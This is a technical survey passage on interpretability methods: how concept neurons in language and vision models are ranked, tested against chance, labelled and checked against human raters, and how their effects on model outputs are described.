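Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison on LLaMA-2 7B. They switched off the neurons that each rule selected for a language and measured perplexity in every language. Switching off the LAPE neurons mainly harmed the intended language. Switching off neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern by language. Replacing activation rates with mean activations in the entropy formula also worked less well. For example, switching off the neurons it selected for Indonesian affected Spanish.

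### How far the ranking methods agree

Rankings are hard to compare because no one knows the correct list of neurons for a concept. A common check is to train a classifier on the top neurons and measure its accuracy, but *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a weak test of a ranking. For parts of speech in BERT, a classifier had an accuracy of 0.96 with the top 100 neurons from the mean-difference ranking and 0.92 with 100 random neurons.

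The study instead measured how much six ranking methods agreed with one another. Difference of means and intersection over union (IoU) used activations directly. Three others used the weights of a linear classifier, each trained with a different penalty. Lasso favours a few strong neurons, ridge spreads the weight over correlated neurons, and elastic net combines the two. The sixth method fitted bell curves to the activations and added neurons one at a time.

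Fan and colleagues compared the top 10 to 50 neurons for each concept in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which have 768 neurons in each layer. The concepts were parts of speech, semantic tags and types of phrase.

Some pairs of the best methods shared over 60% of their top neurons. In BERT, the difference of means and elastic net shared 66%, and elastic net and lasso shared 64%. Ridge and IoU never shared more than about 30% with any other method, and the bell-curve method shared little with any other. Random selections overlapped by less than 3%.

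The 64% is unsurprising because elastic net includes the lasso penalty. The 66% is more informative because one method trains a classifier and the other only compares averages. For parts of speech, the difference of means came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer when each method was scored against a combined ranking of the others.

This makes it a reasonable first choice, but agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several similar methods can agree and be wrong when a different one is right. All six methods also used the same texts, so a misleading pattern in those texts could affect every ranking.

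Some concepts may not be represented well by any single neuron. *k*-sparse probing can test for this by training a classifier that uses at most *k* neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used it to study mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Neurons in these sub-networks were less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and the difference grew as each token used a smaller part of the network. In their paper, "expert" means a sub-network, whereas Suau and colleagues use it for a single neuron.

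### Shared neurons and human similarity judgements

If the experts for "cat" reflect how the model represents cats, similar concepts should share experts. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ExpertLens* by comparing the overlap between concepts' expert neurons with human judgements of how similar the concepts are. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions saved during training.

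The overlap matched human judgements about as well as people agree with one another, and better than word or sentence embeddings did. Model size had little effect on the match, although larger models had more experts per concept. In the 2026 journal version, Fedzechkina and colleagues report that expert neurons also outperformed SAE features.

General concepts such as "animal" shared expert neurons with their specific concepts, and this hierarchy disappeared when the team assigned specific concepts to general ones at random. Pairs of specific concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", shared even more neurons than either did with "animal". These results are good evidence that the rankings contain information about meaning, but they are also a reason not to call an expert for "cat" a "cat neuron", because many of the same neurons rank highly for "dog".

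Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found much less sharing between personality traits. They used the 60 statements of a questionnaire for the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, with 12 for each trait. For each neuron and trait, they calculated average precision with statements about the other four traits as negatives. Their main model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

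The 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for each trait clustered around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. For every pair of traits, the top 10% of neurons overlapped far less than two random selections would. Harada and Hamada take this as a sign that most of these neurons belong to a single trait.

The method itself produces much of this separation. A neuron that ranks the extraversion statements first must rank the agreeableness statements lower, so a high score for one trait makes a high score for another less likely. Even if the neurons ordered the 60 statements at random, a similar selection by AUC would give an overlap of only about 40% of the usual chance level, which would be a fairer baseline than 100%.

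Another problem is that the prompt included an instruction to name the trait and a list of the five options, and the activations came from its last token. Some of the neurons may therefore represent the answer the model is about to give instead of the content of the statement.

Harada and Hamada also set the top 30% of neurons for a target trait to very high values and those for the true trait to very low ones. For some traits, this changed a linear classifier's prediction to the target in over 80% of cases. The model's own answer changed to the target in at most about half of cases, and often changed to extraversion when the target was another trait. A group this large probably contains many neurons that are only weakly connected to the trait.

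### The negative texts decide what "exclusive" means

A neuron can separate a concept perfectly from one set of negative texts and not at all from another. Suppose the concept is "note" in the musical sense, half of the test sentences are positive, and a neuron activates on the word "note" whatever it means. Its average precision is 1 if the negative sentences lack the word, but only 0.5, the chance level, if they use "note" to mean a written reminder.

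Suau and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large with both kinds of negative sentences. When the negatives lacked the concept's word, 202 of 1,344 concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997. When the negatives contained the word in another sense, only 10 of 297 concepts had a unit that reached even 0.985. Many neurons that appear to detect a word's meaning may therefore be detecting the word itself.

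The choice of languages has the same effect on LAPE. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish will look specific to French if the dataset includes no other Romance language. If the dataset includes both, the neuron may still count as specific to each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that such shared neurons count as language-specific if their entropy is low enough. With seven languages, for example, rates of 0.6 in two of them and 0.01 in the others give an entropy of 0.90, well below the 1.95 for equal rates.

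Many of the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 70B were shared between languages. The lists for the seven languages had about 34,500 entries but only roughly 23,000 distinct neurons, so each selected neuron appeared on an average of 1.5 lists. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

The overlap also affected the model's answers, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. Switching off the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as far as switching off the Spanish neurons did (2.01). These neurons also matter a lot for Spanish, so the label "French-specific" is too strong.

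Neurons that seem specific to a language may respond to its script rather than to the language itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that models distinguish writing systems more than the structure of languages. This fits an example from Tang and colleagues, in which LLaMA-2 70B, without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. One could separate language from script by also testing the same language in another script and another language in the same script.

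Differences in topic can be similarly misleading. Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which cover different subjects in different languages. Using translations of the same articles would remove most of this difference.

### Chance matches among half a million neurons

Suau and colleagues expected to find experts partly because there were so many units to search. A large search also finds neurons that fit a concept only by luck. The size of this effect is easiest to calculate for AUC. For a neuron unrelated to the concept, AUC averages 0.5 over random choices of texts, with a standard deviation of

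$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{+}+n_{-}+1}{12\,n_{+}\,n_{-}}},$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With 50 of each, this is 0.058. The best of 500,000 unrelated neurons will be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average, at an AUC near 0.77. That could easily pass for a real, if imperfect, concept neuron.

| Positive and negative texts | Standard deviation | Best AUC among 500,000 unrelated neurons |
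|---|---:|---:|
| 12 and 48 | 0.094 | about 0.9 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.77 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 |

These figures are for independent neurons. Correlated neurons behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but this helps little, because with 50 texts in each group the best of only 5,000 neurons would still reach about 0.71. Collecting more texts helps much more than searching fewer neurons.

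The first row matches the personality study, which used 12 positive and 48 negative statements and a model with close to half a million neurons. A high score for one of its neurons is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence for the expert neurons that Suau and colleagues found is much stronger, because an average precision above 0.95 with at least 100 texts in each group is far above what chance would produce.

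Shuffling the concept labels is a simple way to find the chance level for a particular model. One assigns the labels to the texts at random, searches all the neurons again and records the best score, then repeats this many times. A real score should exceed nearly all of the recorded scores. Unlike the formula, shuffling accounts for correlations between neurons. It does not correct for badly chosen negatives, since a neuron that detects the word "note" would easily exceed the shuffled scores.

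### Testing groups of neurons before single ones

A standard correction for multiple tests divides the permitted error rate by the number of neurons. For 500,000 neurons and an overall error rate of 5%, each neuron would need a p-value below 0.0000001, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.8 with 50 texts in each group. This prevents most chance matches but can miss neurons that respond more weakly to the concept. It also treats neurons separately, although many carry the same information.

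In October 2026, *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) proposed a method called CUTTIE that tests groups first:

1. Use one set of inputs to arrange a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. The whole layer is at the top and single units are at the bottom.
2. On new inputs, test whether the whole layer carries information about the target.
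3. If it does, test each of the two branches below it. From here on, the question is whether a group carries information that the rest of the layer lacks.
4. Continue down each branch until a test fails or only one unit is left.

For a group of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$, the method multiplies the p-value by $M/|C|$ and compares the result with the permitted error rate $\alpha$. With 32 units and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit on the unadjusted p-value is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight and 0.0016 for one unit. If each test is valid, the probability of any false finding in the tree is at most 5%.

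In simulations with 32 units, 16 of which carried information about the target, the rate of false findings stayed close to 5%. The 16 units with the highest mean activation included an uninformative unit in almost every run and only about half of the informative ones, no better than a random choice. This is further evidence against choosing units by mean activation, but the simulations did not test rankings by average precision or difference of means.

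The groups helped most when two units detected patterns that usually occurred together. CUTTIE found a group within almost every such pair even with the smallest sample, 200 inputs, half of which it used to build the tree. It needed at least 2,000 inputs to identify the single units reliably.

CUTTIE has a narrower purpose than most searches. If two neurons respond identically to French, neither adds anything to the other, so the method can report the pair but not either neuron alone. Listing every neuron that responds to French would still require examining the members of each group.

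The method has so far been used only on DNA models. In a network that predicts DNA activity in 12 types of zebrafish cell, it selected 112 of 352 units, and many of their patterns matched known protein binding sites. Using it on a language model would probably require far more texts than most concept datasets contain, because a single layer of LLaMA-2 7B has about 11,000 neurons and each test must estimate what the layer's other neurons already predict. The tests also assume independent inputs, so each text should contribute one value per neuron rather than one per token.

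## Testing a label on new inputs and with human raters

A useful label also holds for inputs that were not used to choose it. To check this, a researcher can generate images from the label, collect new photos of the concept, or ask people which images in a dataset show it. The result depends heavily on the test. One set of labels had an average AUC of 0.97 on generated images, but an average correlation of only 0.08 with the neurons' activations on real photos.

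### Generating images from a label

*CoSy* compares a neuron's activations on pictures generated from the label, usually 50, with its activations on a control set of ordinary photos. One of its two scores is AUC. The other is the mean activation difference, divided here by the spread of the control activations:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated pictures} - \text{mean on control photos}}{\text{standard deviation on control photos}}.$$

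Suppose a neuron's activations on five control photos are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.22. If the pictures for one label score 4, 5 and 6, the AUC is 1 and the MAD is 3.3. If those for another label score 14, 15 and 16, the AUC is still 1 but the MAD is 11.4. When every picture for both labels scores higher than every control photo, which *LINE* reports is common, AUC cannot distinguish between the labels.

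A network might respond oddly to generated pictures, so *CoSy* compared them with real photos on the output neurons of four image classifiers. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped strongly. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen classes had 0.44 to 0.49. This is an easy test because a random class is rarely close to the right one, so it does not show that the score can distinguish "dog" from "poodle". Generated pictures also bias the score towards narrow labels.

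The team then scored labels for hidden neurons in six models. The average AUC was about 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.88 for INVERT and 0.56 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage on this score because it picks its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT on MAD in all four convolutional networks. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model can barely draw, so its low scores may partly reflect the image generator's limits.

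*LINE* shows how far a method can raise these scores. Over ten rounds, a language model proposes new labels, an image generator makes five pictures of each, and the method selects the label whose pictures produce the highest mean activation. This selection criterion is close to what *CoSy* measures, and both use the same image generator. The table compares average scores for 100 neurons in each of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on the scene dataset Places365. The correlations are with SigLIP's judgements of real photos. In Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), one model describes crops of the top images and a language model summarises the descriptions.

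| Method | AUC, ImageNet | Correlation, ImageNet | AUC, Places365 | Correlation, Places365 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *LINE* | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| DnD | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

On Places365, DnD tied for the lowest AUC but had the highest correlation. With a different image generator, *LINE*'s AUC fell but stayed above the other methods', and the correlation hardly changed. A generated-image test is therefore more convincing when its generator did not help choose the label.

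*LINE* also used an image-editing model to remove the object named in the label from real photos while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train cut the activation of the matching neuron almost to zero. This separates the effect of an object from that of its usual background better than a new picture does. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added visible errors, so someone has to check the edited photos before trusting the result.

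### How filtering raises SIEVE's score

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made the generated-image test part of the labelling method. Their method, SIEVE, works as follows:

1. Divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median, and drop the neuron unless the ratio exceeds 10.
2. Take the 20 images that most activate the neuron, crop each to the most active region, and group similar crops.
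3. For each group, choose the two labels from a fixed list that CLIP matches best to the crops.
4. Generate images from each label and calculate the activation rate, which is the share of them that activate the neuron above the 99th percentile from the first step.
5. Discard every label whose activation rate is below the average for all labels.

The first step removes neurons with no clear preference, using the ratio of a neuron's 99th percentile activation to its median. It keeps a neuron with a 99th percentile of 3 and a median of 0.2, which has a ratio of 15, but removes one with the same 99th percentile and a median of 0.5, which has a ratio of 6. The ratio requires a positive median, so it would not work for most SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

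The grouping lets a neuron have several labels, and the last two steps can reject some of them. One ResNet-18 neuron had the candidates "curly dense coat", with an activation rate of 98%, and "small round beards", which was rejected with a rate of 26%. The rejected label may have been partly right, because its rate was still 26 times that of the probing dataset, where only 1% of photos exceed the threshold.

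On ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. The two averages are not directly comparable because SIEVE had already discarded its labels with low activation rates, which raises the average even if no label improves. For example, if CLIP-Dissect's rates were spread evenly between 16% and 100%, their average would be 58%, and discarding every label below that average would raise it to 79%.

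Without the label filter, SIEVE's rate was 72.9%, so the filter accounts for almost half of its 28-point lead. Some of the remaining 15 points may come from the neuron filter, which leaves SIEVE with neurons that are easier to label. Ji and colleagues do not report CLIP-Dissect's score with the same two filters. With neither filter and no grouping, SIEVE scored 45.6%, well below CLIP-Dissect.

Output neurons allow a fairer comparison because their correct labels are known. When both methods chose from a list of common words, the average similarity between label and class name was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With the Broden concepts, it was 0.785 for SIEVE and 0.794 for CLIP-Dissect. These results are little evidence that SIEVE finds better labels, although its filter is useful to anyone who prefers no label to a doubtful one. Researchers who filter labels should also report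 how many neurons still have one, and calculate the final rate on a second batch of images, since some labels pass the first batch by luck.

Generated images are less reliable for specialised subjects. SIEVE's activation rate was 84.4% for a network trained on Places365 and 75.5% for one trained on satellite photos. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell from 56.9% to 43.2%. The generated images looked little like real aerial photos, so a correct label could fail the test.

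### Collecting new photos

Real photos avoid this problem. Dalal and colleagues tested 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. The labels came from concept induction, a logic-based search through about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each label, the team collected photos from Google Images and recorded how often they activated the neuron, and how often photos of other things did. They used four thresholds: any activation, and 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum.

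The table shows the percentage of photos that activated the neuron. A central reservation is the strip between the two sides of a main road.

| Label | Matching photos, any activation | Other photos, any activation | Other photos, over 20% | Other photos, over 40% | Other photos, over 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| crosswalk | 88.8 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| buffet | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
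| building | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| central reservation | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |

"Central reservation" has the highest hit rate of the four labels but is the worst label, because the neuron also activates on 85% of photos of other things. The two rates differ by only about 11 percentage points, compared with 61 for "crosswalk". Raising the threshold removes most false alarms, but the published figures include the hit rate only for the lowest threshold, so it is unclear how many photos of central reservations would still activate the neuron at 60% of its maximum.

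Requiring several neurons to activate together also reduces false alarms. The three skyscraper neurons from the first section activated together on 95% of skyscraper photos but on only 29% of other photos. If their errors were independent, their separate false-alarm rates of 52% to 70% would give a joint rate of about 20%, so the neurons tend to activate on the same wrong photos.

Dalal and colleagues checked whether the false-alarm rates held for other photos by using 1,050 images from ADE20K, the dataset on which they had trained the classifier. Its annotations were incomplete, so crowd workers marked which of the concepts each image showed. The false-alarm rate was significantly lower on ADE20K than on the Google photos in 72 of 132 comparisons. It was higher for some labels. At the 20% threshold, the "buffet" neuron activated on 25.8% of ADE20K images without a buffet, twice the rate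 on Google photos.

The team then tested the lower rates as a group and again found a significant decrease. This adds little, because they had picked those comparisons for having shown a decrease. A false-alarm rate depends on which other photos the test includes, so any report of the rate should describe those photos.

*Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (Das, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) applied the same test to a network that sorts news stories into four topics. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the neuron's concepts and 20 that did not. In the first round, 31 of 53 neurons activated strongly on at least eight of ten matching sentences. Only 25 of those 31 did so again in the second round, with ten new sentences.

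Ten sentences are too few for a firm conclusion, because a neuron that responds to 70% of matching sentences has a 38% chance of passing one round. The non-matching sentences may also have been too easy. Seven of the 25 neurons had the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", but they may respond to world news in general, since that is one of the network's four topics. Sentences about an election in France would help test this.

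### Asking people about the whole range of activations

Most studies show human raters only a neuron's top images. The version of *Beyond Top Activations* published in 2026 instead estimates the correlation between a neuron's activations and people's judgements over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Raters see a label and 15 images at a time, and select those that show the concept.

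Having three people judge every image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would be cheaper but nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

The study therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ be the activation and the concept value for image $x_i$, after subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ over the dataset, so the most informative images are those where this product is furthest from zero. The true concept values are unknown before the study, so SigLIP provides rough guesses. If $p$ is the probability of picking an image at random and $q$ is the probability of picking it under the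 new scheme, then

$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\,p(x_i), \qquad r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

An image that is 100 times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample gets a weight of 1/100. Because part of the mixture is sampled at random, no image gets a weight above 5, so one bad SigLIP estimate can't dominate the result.

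This sampling scheme reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the benefit depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. For concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly, the average error with 180 images was 9% of the true correlation, compared with 68% for random sampling. For concepts that SigLIP detects little better than chance, the error was 27% with either scheme.

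### Combining unreliable ratings

In a trial with known answers, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of 50,000 images, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 images and wrongly mark about 11,500. A majority vote among a few raters would still leave thousands of errors.

The study instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an image shows the concept. This combines the ratings with a prior, the probability before anyone has rated the image. If $k$ of $m$ raters mark an image and each errs with probability $\eta$, then

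$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{ratings})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{ratings})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2k-m}.$$

With an error rate of 23%, the fraction in brackets is about 3.35. If the prior is 5% and two of three raters mark the image, the probability that the concept is present rises to only 15%, although a majority vote would count it as present. If all three raters mark the image, the probability is 66%.

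The prior can be set to 5% for every image or taken from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 90%, marks from two of three raters raise that to 97%. Using Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it reduced the study's cost from about $90,000 to $2,160.

### Which labels the raters supported

The researchers first compared eight methods using SigLIP alone and kept the best five. They then used these five to label 100 random neurons from the last group of layers in ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, producing 1,000 labels. Each label cost $2.16 to evaluate, with three people rating each of 180 images.

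One of the five methods was MAIA, a language-model agent that generates and edits images to run experiments on a neuron. Linear Explanations, which normally combines several concepts, was limited to one. The table gives the average correlations. The first three columns of figures use SigLIP's prior, and the last uses a 5% prior for every image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Both | Both, 5% prior |
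|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations ranked first on average and CLIP-Dissect second. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with half as many images per label, found the same top two.

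The size of the lead is less certain. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to select its labels, so a prior from SigLIP probably favours it. With the 5% prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

A separate test without SigLIP scores gives Linear Explanations some support. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers chose the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons chosen using labels from Linear Explanations detected the classes best on all three datasets. Their average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, but on Places365 the two methods were almost equal.

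MAIA and DnD, the newer methods that rely on language models, did not beat the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because both methods concentrate on strongly activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more. MAIA's labels ranged from good descriptions, such as "vibrant green elements in nature", to "undetermined selectivity". MAIA also took about 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, compared with one hour for Linear Explanations and five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. Both methods ran on language models from 2024 (GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B for DnD), so newer models might do better.

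### Why even the best correlations are low

A correlation of 0.21 means that the label accounts for only about 4.4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The label can still be correct. If a neuron responds equally to 25 unrelated, equally rare concepts, a perfect label for one of them would have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$.

Many ResNet-50 neurons respond to several things, such as one that activated on both trains and invertebrates. They also activate to some degree on a large share of images, which no single concept can predict. Restricting Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron lowered its automated score on this layer from 0.38 to 0.24. Some ViT-B/16 neurons had correlations above 0.5 with a single label, including one that seemed to respond only to ibex and mountain goats, so scores can be much higher when a neuron is simple.

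Rating errors also lower the correlations. Agreement among the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for ViT-B/16 labels. In the trial with known answers, agreement was 0.77 among three of the researchers and 0.40 among the crowd workers. Careful raters would help, but vague labels caused some of the disagreement.

Correlations from different studies are hard to compare. For CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50 layer, the automated score was 0.19 in *Beyond Top Activations* and 0.033 in *LINE*. A likely reason is that one used SigLIP's estimated probabilities and the other its raw similarities.

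The ranking of methods may also differ for other units. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, which tend to have a single meaning that the top inputs can reveal, but they did not test this. They also note that Network Dissection might do better on early layers, and that crowd workers may prefer simple labels to correct ones that require expert knowledge.

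### What to test first on a limited budget

For a large set of labels on ordinary photos, a sensible order is:

1. **Score every label automatically.** Calculate the correlation with SigLIP's judgements on images that played no part in choosing the labels. Processing 50,000 images takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the results serve for every label. In the trial, this was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label.
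2. **Try new inputs on the labels that pass.** Use generated pictures for common objects and real photos for specialised subjects. Include near misses and examples of a broader concept, and report the activation rate for each group.
3. **Pay raters to check the labels that matter most.** With 100 to 1,000 ratings per label, at a cost of 0.40 to 4 dollars, it is best to combine them with SigLIP's prior. With more than 1,000, the ratings are more accurate without it. With fewer than 100, the automated score alone is better.

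For medical images or other subjects that SigLIP handles badly, expert ratings should come first, even if they cover only a few labels.

At the study's price, a researcher with 200 dollars could have people check about 90 labels. To estimate the quality of the whole set, the researcher should choose those labels at random, because checking only the labels with the highest automated scores would make the set look better than it is.

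## Checking what the neuron does to the model's output

Two units can activate on the same inputs and still affect a model's output differently, because a unit's incoming weights determine when it activates and its outgoing weights how that activation affects later layers.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 on the word "green", and "green" is an accurate input label for both. For each point of activation, the first adds 2 to the score of "green" as the next word, while the second adds 2 to the score of "#", the symbol that starts a colour code. The first neuron therefore adds 6 to the score of "green", and the second adds 6 to the score of "#".

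### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a real pair of this kind from their work at Anthropic. The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a network that resembles an SAE but learns to imitate the computation of a model's layers instead of reconstructing their activations. Both features were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass.

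| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Top inputs | Code that mentions green | Code that mentions green |
| Words it promotes directly | Words for green | Words for green |
| Later features it feeds | Writing hex colour codes | Naming colours, including saying "green" |
| Answer about grass when suppressed | Still "green" | "Red" |

Hex codes specify colours in six characters, such as 00FF00 for green. Because Feature A feeds into features that produce these codes, the team asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing Feature A changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue. If the team had asked only the question about grass, Feature A would have seemed to have no effect on the model's answers.

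### Finding the words a unit promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to describe a unit by its effect. The first, VocabProj, uses only the model's weights:

1. Take the vector $v$ that the unit adds to the model's internal state when it activates.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, then multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts an internal state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary: $w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$.
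3. Give the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest to a language model, which writes the description.

VocabProj misses any effect that passes through later layers, which is why the two green features look alike in this respect. The second method, TokenChange, includes those effects:

1. Run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and record every token's logit at every position.
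2. Repeat this with the unit's activation fixed at a high value.
3. Average each token's change in logit over all positions and passages.
4. Give the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most to a language model.

Random passages may not contain the contexts in which the unit affects the model's output. A feature that helps the model write hex codes might have little effect in a passage from a novel, even at a high activation.

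Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on top inputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones, and the description passed if the unit's mean activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model being studied produced text with the unit amplified, and with each of two random units amplified. A judge read all three texts and chose the one that matched the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

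The table shows, for three models, the percentage of SAE feature descriptions that passed. The margins of error are roughly 2 to 3 points.

| Evidence for the description | Input test, Gemma 2 2B | Output test, Gemma 2 2B | Output test, Llama 3.1 8B | Output test, GPT-2 small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top inputs | 56.6 | 49.2 | 71.8 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 64.2 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 72.0 | 43.4 |
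| All three, one description from the combined evidence | 66.6 | 64.9 | 71.2 | 47.2 |
| All three, separate descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 75.4 | 46.9 |

Descriptions based on outputs did clearly better on Gemma's output test, but not on Llama's or GPT-2's. The case for combining the evidence is stronger, since in each column at least one combination beat every method used alone. But the input test is lenient, because none of its unrelated sentences come close to fitting the description.

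The team also compared the top-input and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activated on text about business competition and promoted words for war, as in "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear connection.

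Describing outputs also takes little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every ordinary neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less computation with VocabProj than with top inputs, and about 390 times less with TokenChange. SAE features take roughly ten times more with any of the three methods, so the ratios stay the same. But VocabProj and TokenChange describe effects as lists of words, so they work poorly for a feature that tracks a token's position.

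Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which no text in a probing dataset activates. Prompts built from the words each feature promotes and suppresses activated 62% of the dead features sampled from Gemma's main internal state, and 9% of those from its MLP layers, where its ordinary neurons are. The test was lenient, because a feature counted as activated if any one of about 1,600 prompts activated it. Most of the successes came from a single word placed directly after the start-of-text marker, an unusual position that may explain some of the activations.

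### Listing the later features that a unit feeds

Goel and colleagues described each feature by the later features it affects most. In a transcoder, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (d \cdot e),$$

where $d$ is the vector that the earlier feature writes and $e$ is the vector that the later feature reads. The dot product $d \cdot e$ is a fixed connection strength, but many strong connections never matter because the two features are never active together. The team therefore used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which adjusts each connection for how the features activate together on real text. If a feature has a connection of 2 to a feature it never activates with and 0.5 to one it often activates with, the second ranks higher.

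This adjustment makes the ranking depend on the dataset. *Circuit Insights* notes that TWERA values often differ greatly from the raw connection strengths, so a description based on them has some of the same weakness as one based on top inputs.

To test whether the extra information helps, Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be the right one. The score was

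$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---:|
| Top inputs | 0.457 |
| Top inputs and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top inputs and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the correct feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4. The list of later features helped more than the promoted words did, but even the best result is closer to chance than to a perfect score. Top inputs did poorly partly because the team chose features whose top inputs and promoted words looked alike.

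Ten groups is also a very small sample. If each group had four features and the model ranked them at random, the average over ten groups would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, which is more than the whole improvement. Presenting the features in different orders reduces some of this noise but does not add new groups. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

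In one case, three features seemed related to blue when the model named the colour of a sapphire. Their connections to later parts of the model suggested that one concerned colours in general, one the red-green-blue colour system and one the name "blue". Suppressing only the feature for the name changed the answer.

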